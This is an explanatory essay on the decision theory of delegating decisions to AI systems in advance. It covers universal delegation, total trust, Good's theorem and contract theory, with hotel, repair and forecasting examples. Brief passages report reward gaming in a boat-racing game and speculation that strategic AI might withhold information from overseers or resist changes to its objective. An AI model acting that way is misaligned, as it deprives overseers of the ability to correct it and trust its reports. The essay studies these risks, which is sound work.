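# Delegating decisions to an AI before the decision problems are known

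## What is decided when an AI is given authority in advance?

Delegation means letting somebody else decide on one's behalf. An investor leaves the choice of shares to a fund manager, and a patient leaves dozens of small choices to a surgeon. AI systems with tools to run code, send messages or place orders now act as delegates too. A person can approve or refuse each action the AI proposes, or can grant authority once and let the AI act on whatever comes up. The second arrangement is delegation in advance, or *ex ante* delegation, because the person grants authority before knowing which particular decisions will arise.

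Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a change from the first arrangement towards the second. Claude Code, a programming assistant, used to ask its user to approve each action. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with an automated check that reviews each action, allows the safe ones, and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Many users had already moved in that direction while manual approval was still the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Somebody who starts a session in auto mode cannot list the file edits and commands that will follow, so they are accepting a way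 of deciding, with certain actions ruled out.

### The parties and the problems

The *principal* is the person or organisation that decides whether to hand over decisions, and whose payoffs count. The *delegate* is the AI (in some models a person) that decides on the principal's behalf. In a Claude Code session, the user is the principal and the program is the delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegation in the full sense is more than splitting up work, because it also gives the delegate authority, which raises questions of responsibility and accountability. Decision theory covers only who should pick the option, and leaves accountability for the result to law and management.

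The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates picking an option with a person who must either take an umbrella or leave it at home. Whether it rains is the *state of the world*, a fact outside the person's control that affects how the choice turns out. Suppose staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to this person, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 7, and getting wet is worth 0. These numbers are *payoffs*, and they measure whatever the person cares about, which need not be money.

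A *decision problem* is a set of options, each with a payoff that depends on facts not yet known. This is also the definition in Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a formal treatment of when to hand decisions to an AI. They write an option as a function O that assigns a number to every state ω. If the principal gives state ω the probability π(ω), the *expected payoff* of the option is the average of its payoffs weighted by those probabilities:

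E[O] = Σ π(ω) × O(ω), summed over all states.

With a 40% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it yields 7 whether or not it rains, so the person should take it.

Unlike the umbrella's owner, who is unsure only about the weather, a principal who delegates in advance also doesn't know what the choices will be. The *problem distribution*, written μ, gives the probability that the principal assigns to each decision problem that may arise. Someone about to hand a diary to an AI assistant might expect seven requests in ten to concern meetings, two to concern travel and one to concern an unpaid invoice. The expected payoff of a way of deciding across all these problems is then an average over both the problems and the states.

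### A firm with machines to repair

A firm may install an AI to decide which machines to repair. A breakdown costs the firm one unit of money, and a repair costs a fraction of that, c, which varies by job (for example, 0.1 for a new belt and 0.8 for a rebuilt motor). Each job is a decision problem with two options: repair the machine, which costs c whatever its condition, or leave it alone, which costs nothing if it keeps running and 1 if it breaks down. The state of the world is whether the machine would fail without repair, and the problem distribution is the manager's view of how likely each value of c is.

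Half the machines would fail without a repair. Without the AI, the manager knows only this, and the price of a job is unrelated to the machine's condition. The AI estimates each machine's chance of failure as either 90% or 10%, each half the time. Its estimate is on the correct side of 50% for four machines in five, so 80% of the machines it marks "90%" would fail, as would 20% of those it marks "10%". Its estimates are therefore much more informative than the manager's, but overconfident.

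The manager must decide whether to give the AI authority before knowing which jobs will come. Cost and speed are among the reasons to decide this early, but the timing changes what the manager has to compare. The manager must compare their own way of deciding with the AI's across all the jobs that may arrive, rather than judge a single repair.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann and colleagues weigh three things about the delegate, and they let the principal be unsure of all three.

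The first item in their list is accuracy, which they define as how well calibrated the delegate's beliefs are. Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 90% happen nine times in ten. The repair example shows that this definition is too narrow. The manager's "half of them will fail" is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one machine from another, which the AI's figures can do despite being badly calibrated. A sensible measure of accuracy has to reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The AI's overconfidence matters only for jobs where the difference between 80% and 90%, or between 10% and 20%, would change the decision.

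Alignment is how closely the delegate's objectives match the principal's. If developers had trained the repair AI to keep machines running at any price, it would order more repairs than the firm paying for them would want. This can happen without a hidden agenda, and Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents arguably have none. They trace much of the trouble to designers who specify an imperfect or incomplete objective. Delegation in advance makes such gaps hard to avoid. Buchanan and Foster (2026) observe in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a principal cannot spell out its preferences for every unforeseen decision. Where the instructions leave a tradeoff open, the model's default preferences decide it. They had twelve language models choose between investments that differed in return and risk. Every model was risk-averse, but to different degrees,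 so the models chose different portfolios from the same options. Buchanan and Foster also trained chosen attitudes to risk into one open model, which suggests that a principal can close the gap for tradeoffs it anticipates.

Reach is the range of options and problems that a decision-maker can access. The repair AI might be able to book a night crew that the manager cannot contact. Greater reach can help or hurt. Herrmann and colleagues note that an AI may have options that a person may lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may bring about situations such as high-stakes automated negotiations. An AI with more reach may therefore face a different distribution of problems than the principal would.

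The three can offset one another. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and trust doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like, because the adviser and the doctor know more. Herrmann and colleagues give such cases as their reason for asking when an AI is aligned *enough*, instead of waiting for perfect alignment. Conversely, an AI that shared all the repair manager's aims but guessed at random would be worth nothing to the firm.

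### Three standards for saying yes

How good must the delegate be? The most demanding answer is that it must do at least as well as the principal on every decision problem whatever. Herrmann and colleagues say that a principal who judges an AI in this way "values" it; *universal delegation* is a plainer name. Write S for the delegate's strategy, which is the option it would pick in each state given what it believes there. Universal delegation then requires that, for every decision problem and every option O in it,

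E[S] ≥ E[O],

with both sides calculated from the principal's own probabilities. The condition does not demand that every decision turn out well. A good forecaster will sometimes recommend an umbrella on a dry day. But it does cover every problem that anyone could construct, including those the principal never expects to meet.

A second standard asks only that the delegate do at least as well on average over the problems likely to arise, each weighted by its probability under μ. An AI can pass this test and fail the first. Suppose a hotel manager is thinking of handing two kinds of decision to an AI. It sets room prices well because it can predict demand, but it is too strict about refunds and drives away guests. The expected payoffs per decision, in dollars, are these:

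| Decision problem | Manager decides | AI decides | Best choice with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a room price | 60 | 100 | 110 |
| Settling a refund claim | 50 | 30 | 60 |

The AI does worse on refunds, so universal delegation fails at once. If the two problems are equally likely, however, the AI earns 65 on average and the manager 55, and handing over both is the better choice. The verdict depends on μ. Once refund claims make up more than two thirds of the decisions, the manager does better on average. (If the manager could hand over prices and keep refunds, that would be better still, but this means drawing up a limit in advance and being able to enforce it.)

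Both calculations need probabilities, and the average needs probabilities for the problems themselves. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who has no such probabilities. In its example, a company enters a new market where a local manager can see the conditions and headquarters cannot. The manager wants to run a bigger operation, and so would invest more than headquarters wants. Headquarters has too little experience of the market to say how often each kind of condition will occur, and it must set the limits of the manager's discretion before any of them does. In the paper, headquarters chooses the rule whose worst case is least bad. That rule gives headquarters a guarantee that holds whichever conditions arise, so headquarters can choose it without believing that the worst will happen.

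The worst case can be measured by the lowest payoff or by the largest *regret*, and in the hotel example the two measures give opposite answers. Regret is how much less a decision yields than the best option would have yielded, given the facts. Judged by the lowest payoff in the table, the manager should refuse to delegate, since the AI's lowest payoff is 30 and the manager's is 50. Judged by regret, the manager should delegate, since the AI falls short by 10 on prices and 30 on refunds, while the manager falls short by 50 and 10. In the model of He and colleagues, the two measures agree because a fully informed principal would lose nothing in any state, so the loss equals the regret. They differ in the hotel example because more is at stake in a room price than in a refund.

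### The assumption that both parties maximise

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the AI both maximise expected payoff, meaning that each has definite probabilities and aims and picks the option that does best on average according to them. They concede that this rarely holds in practice, least of all for AI systems built from neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or change with context. They keep the assumption for two reasons. First, it provides a benchmark for what a rational principal would do, which people can adjust for their own limits. Second, it makes their negative results conservative. They argue that if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when the AI is orderly and transparent, delegating to an opaque and disorderly AI can only be harder.

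Experiments on language models partly support the concession. The models that Buchanan and Foster tested ranked investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option to a different place in the menu could change the value a model gave it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed a model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of one) without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that do reason before answering.

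*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives stronger evidence of disorder. If a model's choices came from a single ranking plus random noise, a model that picks A over B in 60% of trials and B over C in 70% would pick A over C in at least 70%. The study found violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, which a single ranking with that kind of noise cannot explain.

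The difficulty with delegating in advance is how to define a decision problem. A set of options with payoffs determines what an ideal maximiser will choose, except in ties, but not what a language model will choose, because the model may answer differently when the same options are in another order. To predict such a delegate's choices, a principal needs probabilities for how problems will be presented as well as for which problems will arise.

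The preferences a model shows in tests can also fail to affect how well it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and the resulting rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after the models were simply urged to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons, so they had room to improve. None of the seven was among the strongest models available, but the result is a reason to be wary of judging a delegate's alignment by asking what it prefers.

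These departures weaken the second of the two reasons more than the first. Universal delegation is probably harder to justify when the delegate is disorderly, but disorder need not be an obstacle on a narrow set of problems. People sensibly let a thermostat control the heating, though it has no beliefs or aims. The average standard doesn't require the delegate to be a maximiser either. The formula Herrmann and colleagues use for expected performance takes as input a rule that accepts some gambles and refuses others, and it works equally well whether that rule comes from coherent aims or from a record of what the AI has done.

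## Why decide before the problems appear?

Instead of deciding in advance, the hotel manager who was thinking of handing room prices and refunds to an AI could wait to see each problem before choosing who should settle it. The AI would then set the prices and the manager would settle the refunds. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, this earns $75 per decision on average, compared with $65 for handing over everything and $55 for handing over nothing.

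Herrmann and colleagues assume that a principal has to commit to an AI before particular problems arise. The hotel example suggests that this assumption needs an argument, and a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good makes the point general. Good proved that waiting for free information never lowers the expected payoff. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces an earlier version of the result to two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper.

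### Good's theorem

Suppose the principal can choose between several arrangements, such as "the AI decides" and "I decide". Write p(e) for the probability that problem e arises, and v(a, e) for the expected payoff of arrangement a in that problem. Let a* be the arrangement with the highest average, which is the one a principal would choose if they had to commit now. A principal who waits can choose the best arrangement for whichever problem arises, and the best is at least as good as a*:

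max v(a, e) ≥ v(a*, e), for every problem e.

Multiplying both sides by p(e) and adding up over all the problems gives

Σ p(e) × max v(a, e) ≥ Σ p(e) × v(a*, e).

The left side is the expected payoff of waiting, and the right side is the expected payoff of committing. The two are equal only if nothing the principal might learn would make another arrangement better than a*. In the hotel example, a refund claim would make another arrangement better, so waiting is strictly better. Good's version is more general because e can be the result of any observation, such as a weather forecast heard before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

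In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use "free" to mean that the person spends no money or time and misses no opportunity by looking. Looking must also not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with a film scene in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, strikes it to check that it is dry. Finally, the person must be certain that they will use the information well, unlike Skyrms's "compulsive loser", who learns the right lesson from an experiment and then picks the worst option.

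Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even when looking takes no time, money or effort. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. A glance can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so a person who has looked will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and will lose. If the hand points at an even number, two of the three open positions are odd, so the person bets on odd and loses again. Somebody who foresees this should refuse to look. The example works only if the person can't work out that the hand is on the middle position of the three, and Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of evidence is open to dispute. Even so, the example is a reason to be careful about quick reviews, since a partial look at a problem could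 mislead in a predictable direction.

A principal who could inspect every problem without using time or resources, and use the findings properly, would not need to commit in advance. An argument for committing must therefore show that the principal can't inspect every problem this way, would misuse the findings, or would learn nothing useful from them.

### The price of checking

The most common reason is that inspecting a problem takes resources. Suppose inspection raises the expected payoff by d compared with the best commitment, and uses resources worth k. The principal should commit when k is greater than d.

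In the hotel, d is $75 − $65 = $10 per decision. If looking at each request takes more than $10 of the manager's time, the manager should hand over everything, including refunds. This figure peaks at about $13 when refund claims make up two thirds of the decisions, the mix at which the manager would find it hardest to choose between the two commitments. It falls towards zero as either kind of problem becomes rare.

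For the firm with machines to repair, d is smaller relative to the stakes. Suppose a breakdown costs $1,000 and repair prices range evenly from nothing to $1,000. The manager, who knows only that half the machines would fail, repairs everything that costs less than $500. The AI repairs a machine that it marks "90%" if the job costs less than $900, and one that it marks "10%" if the job costs less than $100. Because the AI is overconfident, the manager would do better on jobs priced between $100 and $200 or between $800 and $900, by $25 on average. On all other jobs the AI does at least as well. Those two bands contain a fifth of the jobs, so looking at every price before deciding who should handle the job would gain $5 a job. At $60 an hour for the manager's time, any check that takes longer than five minutes isn't worth making. (A program could sort the jobs by price for almost nothing,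 but the manager would have to set the bands in advance.)

Delay and the number of decisions also belong in k. In *Submitting to Authority*, Wernerfelt (2025) cites a study of 56 foremen in a car plant who turned to a new issue every 48 seconds. He is writing about bargaining between a boss and a worker, where the effort of negotiating one task may be trivial but adds up when tasks are small and frequent. The effort of approving an AI's actions one at a time adds up in the same way.

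Comparing k with d assumes that the reviewer improves the result. Some experiments suggest that people may tend to overrule good decisions. If so, d is negative and the principal should commit even when checking is free.

### Buying judgement that one lacks

The hotel manager can easily tell a refund claim from a room price. Deciding whether to approve the particular price the AI proposes is much harder, because the manager would have to know how much guests would pay for the room, and a manager who knew that well would have little need for the AI.

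Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a general form of this difficulty. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance, but they could still expect it to play well. As a chess program gets stronger, people become more confident that it will win, even though they find its next move harder to predict.

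Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, writes that Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, and from this they reached a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. Yudkowsky observes that people are in a similar position towards their own thinking. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what thoughts will come, and relies on a general belief that they will be aimed at winning. So a principal who makes every decision themselves is still trusting a way of deciding whose results they can't foresee.

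A reader's comment beneath the Arbital article objects that anybody could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but the commenter concedes that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. Prediction is therefore possible but so slow that the principal should still commit in advance.

When a principal can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, seeing the answers won't change what the principal does, so d is zero and even a slight burden of review makes it better to commit in advance. But a principal who can't predict an answer may still be able to judge it. Almost anyone can check a finished sudoku, even a hard one that few people could solve quickly. Vinge's Principle therefore supports commitment most strongly where an answer is about as hard to check as to find, as with a subtle positional move in chess. The hotel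 manager can tell prices from refunds without any skill at pricing, so the principle gives the manager no reason to stop sorting them.

Chess also made an abstract belief easier to justify, because the rules were fixed, everyone agreed on what counted as winning, and the programmers could play as many test games as they liked. A principal whose AI will handle an open-ended mix of tasks can have similar but weaker grounds for such a belief.

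### Agreements that come before the work

Sometimes the parties have to reach an agreement before anyone knows what work there will be. The economist Herbert Simon (1951) based a theory of employment on this situation in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*. He worked out when it is rational to prefer an employment contract to a sales contract, and what limits the parties would rationally put on the employer's authority. In the compact version of the model that MacLeod (2000) gives in *Complexity and Contract*, a sales contract fixes a price and a single task, whereas an employment contract fixes a wage and a set of permitted tasks, from which the employer picks one after seeing the circumstances. A larger set gives the employer more flexibility, but the worker asks for a higher wage because the task chosen may be unpleasant.

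Suppose a firm will need either task A or task B tomorrow, with equal probability. The task it needs will be worth $100, and the other $20. A worker would do A for $30 and B for $50. If the firm buys A today under a sales contract, it gets $60 of value on average and pays $30, a gain of $30. If it instead hires the worker to do whichever task it turns out to need, it gets $100 of value and pays a wage of $40 (the average of the worker's two costs), a gain of $60. Now suppose B would cost the worker $130. The firm would still order B whenever it needed B, because the wage is the same whatever it orders. The worker foresees this and asks for $80, which cuts the firm's gain from hiring to $20, less than the $30 it would gain from the sales contract. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, credit Simon with first pointing out this tradeoff between flexibility and the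 employer's temptation to misuse authority.

In Simon's model, a worker agrees to follow orders before knowing what they will be, much as a user delegates decisions to an AI before knowing what they will involve. The employer, like the AI, chooses later, with better information and somewhat different aims. The employer can choose only from a set of permitted tasks, which protects the worker just as a limit on the AI's authority protects the user.

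MacLeod shows that the advantage of early authority disappears if the parties can renegotiate after learning which task is needed and before the work begins. If task B costs the worker $50, a firm that has bought task A but finds it needs B can offer the worker another $20 to switch, and it gains $80 of value by doing so. Authority is then worth having only where haggling is expensive or there is no time for it. MacLeod's examples of having no time are firefighters in a burning building and surgeons who meet something unexpected during an operation. In those cases the employer can't give orders either, so the firefighter has to choose on the city's behalf before anyone could consult it. This is closer to delegating to an AI than Simon's own case is, and it is a strong reason to settle who has authority beforehand.

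Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, doubts that authority adapts work to changing needs any better than the market does. Raith sees hiring a contractor task by task as the realistic alternative to employment. A freelance IT specialist will work on the database instead of the website if the firm needs that today, just as an employee would, but the freelancer can refuse or charge extra. Employment gives the firm a predictable supply of labour and avoids negotiations that fail because neither side knows what the job is worth to the other. Raith also considers letting employees choose their own tasks, and finds that a firm may keep that choice for itself even when the worker would choose more efficiently. That result depends on the wage needed to keep a worker obedient, so it says little about software that draws no wage.

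Wernerfelt argues that the parties can agree without a list of the possible tasks, provided they know how the costs and values of tasks are distributed. In this scheme, the worker gets the same pay in every period and may object that a task is too burdensome only a limited number of times. If one task in ten is that burdensome, a block of 200 tasks allows 20 objections. The boss can insist on the task anyway, but also only a limited number of times. Anyone who exaggerates uses up an objection they may need later. As the blocks grow longer and the parties more patient, the loss compared with an ideal allocation of tasks shrinks towards zero. This is a good argument for committing to a stream of small, frequent tasks on the basis of averages. It doesn't help with a few large decisions, because there are too few of them to average out.

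Avoiding the question by writing down what the delegate should do in every case can be expensive. In MacLeod's calculation, each task in a job can vary in its benefit and its cost, so each added task multiplies the number of combinations. Ten tasks with two levels of benefit and two of cost give about a million combinations, and at one cent to settle each, the contract costs about $10,000. With three levels of each, it costs about $35 million.

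In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the same reasoning to AI. They compare a contract to a *reward function*, the numerical score that an AI learns to maximise in training, and argue that both have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, spelling out what they did think of takes a lot of work, and they can't express or measure some of what they want. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle round the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

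Law and custom fill the gaps in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears on the usual route, the worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded for moving boxes, with no penalty for breakages, will ignore the vase. Since they wrote this in 2018, language models have learned many customs from text, so an AI agent today could well avoid the vase. Other gaps remain, such as the attitude to risk in Buchanan and Foster's experiments.

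Some gaps in a system's reward are deliberate. A developer may release the system now and plan to revise its reward later, or wait until more is known about what the reward should be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the choice depends on the risks of misalignment in the meantime. In the terms of Good's theorem, a developer who waits gains information but loses whatever the system would have achieved before the delayed release.

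The repair firm also has to buy sensors, connect the AI to its records and train its staff before the first job arrives, so it needs an early estimate of how well the AI will perform. The need to invest early is a weaker reason for giving the AI authority, because the firm could make those investments and still approve every repair itself.

### Commitments that other people react to

Good's theorem assumes that looking doesn't change the facts, and this can fail when other people care whether the principal is looking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A subordinate who expects the boss to intervene has less reason to find out which option is best. Suppose an analyst gains 10 if a recommendation is adopted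 and loses 6 in effort by researching it. The analyst will do the research if the boss never overrules recommendations, but not if the boss overrules half of them, because the expected gain is then only 5. The boss may therefore do better by staying uninformed, since a boss who doesn't know enough to overrule anyone can credibly promise not to.

Such promises are otherwise hard to make inside an organisation. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, regardless of the organisation chart. Delegation then rests on a promise that the boss keeps only because doing so is in the boss's long-run interest.

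This argument probably doesn't carry over to AI delegates. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did no better work for outcomes they preferred, so the analyst's calculation doesn't seem to describe them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, in remarks they call speculative, that more strategic systems might withhold information from people who could use it to intervene. If they are right, a principal who stayed uninformed to reassure the AI would give up the means of noticing that it was misaligned, which seems a bad trade.

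The effect on people outside the organisation is more believable. If guests know that the hotel manager can override the AI's prices, some will call to ask for a discount, and the manager will sometimes give in. If they know that nobody can override the prices, they have no reason to call. A commitment like this can also backfire. Guests might discover that the AI lowers its prices after cancellations, and make bookings just to cancel them. The manager would then want to be able to override the AI again.

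### If the principal can take the authority back

Most delegation is not binding in this way. Either side can end the employment contract Wernerfelt describes at any time, and in Raith's model the employer can punish disobedience only by dismissal. A hotel can switch off its pricing AI. A principal who delegates in advance may therefore seem to have committed to very little, and to be able to correct the choice once the problems appear.

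However, withdrawing authority affects only later decisions. Guests have already paid the prices the AI set, and nobody can unsend its messages. The principal also remains committed until they notice that something is wrong, and an AI that makes hundreds of decisions an hour can do a lot before then.

Going back also becomes harder as skills fade. Suppose that after two years without practice the hotel manager would earn $40 on a room price instead of $60. The manager would then do better than the AI only if refund claims made up more than three quarters of the decisions, up from two thirds. If they make up 70%, it makes sense to keep the AI even though adopting it was a mistake. Rebuilt systems also make going back harder. A hotel that has scrapped its old booking software and let its pricing staff go must pay to replace them before it can do without the AI.

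Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a sufficiently strategic AI might resist a change to its objective. They compare this to renegotiating a contract, where the old terms set the starting point and one side may have to buy the other out. They therefore advise designers to plan for later changes when choosing the first objective.

An obvious precaution is to grant authority for a short period and renew it only after looking at the results. Suppose that each renewal costs R, that a fault sets in with a small probability q at each decision, and that every decision from then until the next renewal loses L. If there are n decisions in a period, a fault will on average set in halfway through, and the expected cost per decision is roughly

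R/n + q × L × n/2.

Longer periods reduce the renewal cost per decision but increase the expected loss from faults. If a renewal costs $200, a fault sets in once in 10,000 decisions, and each faulty decision loses $100, the total is lowest with 200 decisions per period, at $2 per decision. With 20 decisions per period, the expected loss from faults would fall from $1 to 10 cents per decision, but renewals would cost $10 per decision. With one decision per period, the principal would have to approve every case.

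The formula assumes that the review finds the fault and that each decision can do only limited damage. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who delegates repeatedly could learn from the results when to trust the AI, but they add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If one bad decision could ruin the firm, renewing the AI's authority more often might not help, because the AI could make that decision on the first day.

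## When is it rational to delegate every possible problem?

If one bad decision could ruin a firm on the first day, the firm might want an AI it could trust with any problem, whichever came up first. Universal delegation requires this, but it covers infinitely many problems, so nobody can check them one at a time. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition on beliefs that settles all of them together, provided the delegate shares the principal's values.

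### Total trust

A principal *totally trusts* a delegate if, on learning that the delegate's estimate of any quantity is at least t, the principal's own estimate is at least t too. Writing D(X) for the delegate's estimate of a quantity X, the condition is

E[X | D(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

The left side is the principal's estimate of X after learning that D(X) is at least t. A quantity is anything that has a numerical value in each state, such as next month's repair bill or the payoff of an option. An event counts as a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the estimate of it is its probability. The condition covers −X as well as X, so if the principal learns that the delegate's estimate of X is at most t, the principal's own estimate of X must also be at most t.

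Dorst and colleagues proved that delegating every possible problem is rational exactly when the principal totally trusts the delegate. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two states, a and b, which the principal thinks equally likely. The delegate assigns probability 0.8 to a if a is the true state, and 0.9 to b if b is. One option yields 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the other does the reverse. The principal expects 0 from either. The delegate expects 0.6 from the better option in state a and 0.8 from the better option in state b, so it chooses correctly in both states and delegation yields 1. Delegating any other problem about these two states would also do at least as well as the principal choosing, because the delegate always gives the true state more probability than the principal does, which makes its estimate of any quantity at least as close to the truth.

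### From a failure of trust to a losing problem

The overconfident repair AI fails the test, because a manager who learns that it has said 90% should believe only 80%.

That gap is why the manager does better on repairs priced between $800 and $900 when a breakdown costs $1,000. At $850, the manager leaves every machine alone, at an average cost of $500. The AI repairs the half it marks "90%" and leaves the rest, a fifth of which break down. Its average cost is 0.5 × $850 + 0.5 × $200 = $525.

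A losing problem like this exists whenever total trust fails. In that case, for some quantity X and some number t, the principal would expect X to be less than t on learning that the delegate's estimate of X is at least t. Suppose the choice is between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum just below t. The delegate takes X if its estimate is at least t, and otherwise takes the sum. But when the estimate is at least t, the principal expects X to be worth less than the sum, so the principal would do better to take the sum every time.

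For the opposite direction, suppose the principal totally trusts the delegate, and let O − S be the amount by which some option O beats the delegate's choice S. A delegate that knows its own beliefs never expects another option to beat the one it picks, so its estimate of O − S is never above zero. By total trust, the principal's estimate isn't above zero either, so the principal expects delegation to do at least as well as O.

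A delegate that is unsure of its own beliefs needs a longer argument, because it may expect to choose badly. If delegation did worse than O, then by total trust the delegate would have to expect some option to beat its own choice in at least one state. Take the option and the state for which it expects the largest such advantage, m. That option must be the delegate's own pick in that state, since any option it liked better would have an even larger advantage. So whenever the delegate's estimate of the advantage reaches m, it has picked the option in question, and the true advantage is zero. A principal who learned that the estimate was at least m would expect 0, and this contradicts total trust. (The full proof also handles ties.)

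### Why exact agreement is too much to ask

An older principle, *Reflection*, requires a principal who learns the delegate's probabilities to adopt them exactly. If ρ stands for those probabilities, then for every event A,

π(A | the delegate's probabilities are ρ) = ρ(A).

The two-state example breaks this rule, even though the principal in it is right to delegate every problem. A principal who learns that the delegate assigns probability 0.8 to state a should infer with certainty that the state is a.

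Dorst and colleagues call a delegate *modest* if it is unsure what its own beliefs are. The delegate in the example is modest because in state a it assigns a 20% chance to being in state b, where it would hold different beliefs. Anyone who learns its beliefs knows something it doesn't, and copying its probabilities would discard that knowledge. AI systems may well be modest in this sense, since a model with poor access to its own workings can be unsure how confident it is.

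A popular repair, called New Reflection, requires the principal to adopt the beliefs that the delegate would have if it, too, learned what its beliefs were. Some delegates meet this condition even though nobody should use them. Suppose a delegate always gives the true state a probability of 0.2 and the false one 0.8. It satisfies New Reflection because it could work out the true state if it learned its own beliefs. Without learning them, it bets on the wrong state every time and loses 1, whereas the principal would have expected 0 from deciding alone.

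When a delegate is sure of its own beliefs, universal delegation requires Reflection, so the principal must be willing to adopt every one of the delegate's probabilities. The requirement is looser for a modest delegate, which is unsure of its own beliefs, but a small change in its probabilities can still make universal delegation irrational. Dorst and colleagues describe a three-state case in which a principal who thinks the states equally likely can delegate everything. They then change only what the delegate would believe in state 2, moving one sixteenth of its probability from state 3 to state 1. After this change, if the delegate is offered a gamble that pays 5 in state 1, loses 1 in state 2 and loses 10 in state 3, it accepts only in state 2, where the gamble loses.

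### Trust on one subject

People can rely on a weather forecaster about rain without letting her choose their pension. A local version of total trust covers such cases. It applies the same test only to quantities that depend on the subject in question, and checks both lower and upper bounds on the expert's estimates.

Suppose a forecaster, Alice, has four possible forecasts for rain tomorrow, and a listener believes the following about them:

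| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 25% | 50% | 35% |
| 0% | 20% | 0% |

Before hearing Alice's forecast, the listener puts the chance of rain at 40%. Reflection fails, because a listener who hears "75%" should believe 70%. But total trust about rain holds. If the listener learns only that Alice's forecast is at least 75%, the chance of rain is (5 + 17.5) ÷ 30 = 75%. If it is at most 25%, the chance is 17.5 ÷ 70 = 25%. Alice's days of certainty offset her overconfidence on other days, but the repair AI has no such days to offset its own.

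A listener who will face some bet on rain, at odds not yet known, should therefore let Alice decide. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Without Alice's forecast, the listener puts the chance of rain at 40%, so they would refuse the ticket and gain nothing. Alice buys it whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%, and gains 0.9 cents a day on average. The listener could gain 1.4 cents a day by hearing the forecast first and buying only when Alice is certain. The test for total trust compares the delegate with a principal who decides without the delegate's information, so a principal who has that information may still decide better than a delegate who passes.

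Alice should still decide only bets that depend on rain alone. Suppose the 72-cent ticket is void unless her forecast is exactly 75%. Alice knows her own forecast, so she buys the ticket on those days, and the listener expects to lose 2 cents each time. This bet depends on Alice's forecast as well as on the weather, so trusting her about rain doesn't justify letting her decide it. For the same reason, a delegate that knows its own beliefs can pass the local test, but not the universal one, without Reflection.

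The repair firm could fix its AI for repair jobs by adjusting its probabilities. If the AI treated its "90%" machines as 80% likely to fail and its "10%" machines as 20% likely, it would do at least as well as the manager at every price. So would any AI that sorted the machines equally well and gave the riskier group a probability between 50% and 80% and the safer group one between 20% and 50%. For example, an underconfident AI that gave 70% and 30% would meet this condition, even though both figures are wrong.

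For a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain or a machine will fail, local trust is enough to justify delegating every bet on the answer. Dorst and colleagues conjectured that the same is true of questions with more possible answers. They proved that delegating every decision on a subject requires total trust about it.

### Accuracy by every measure

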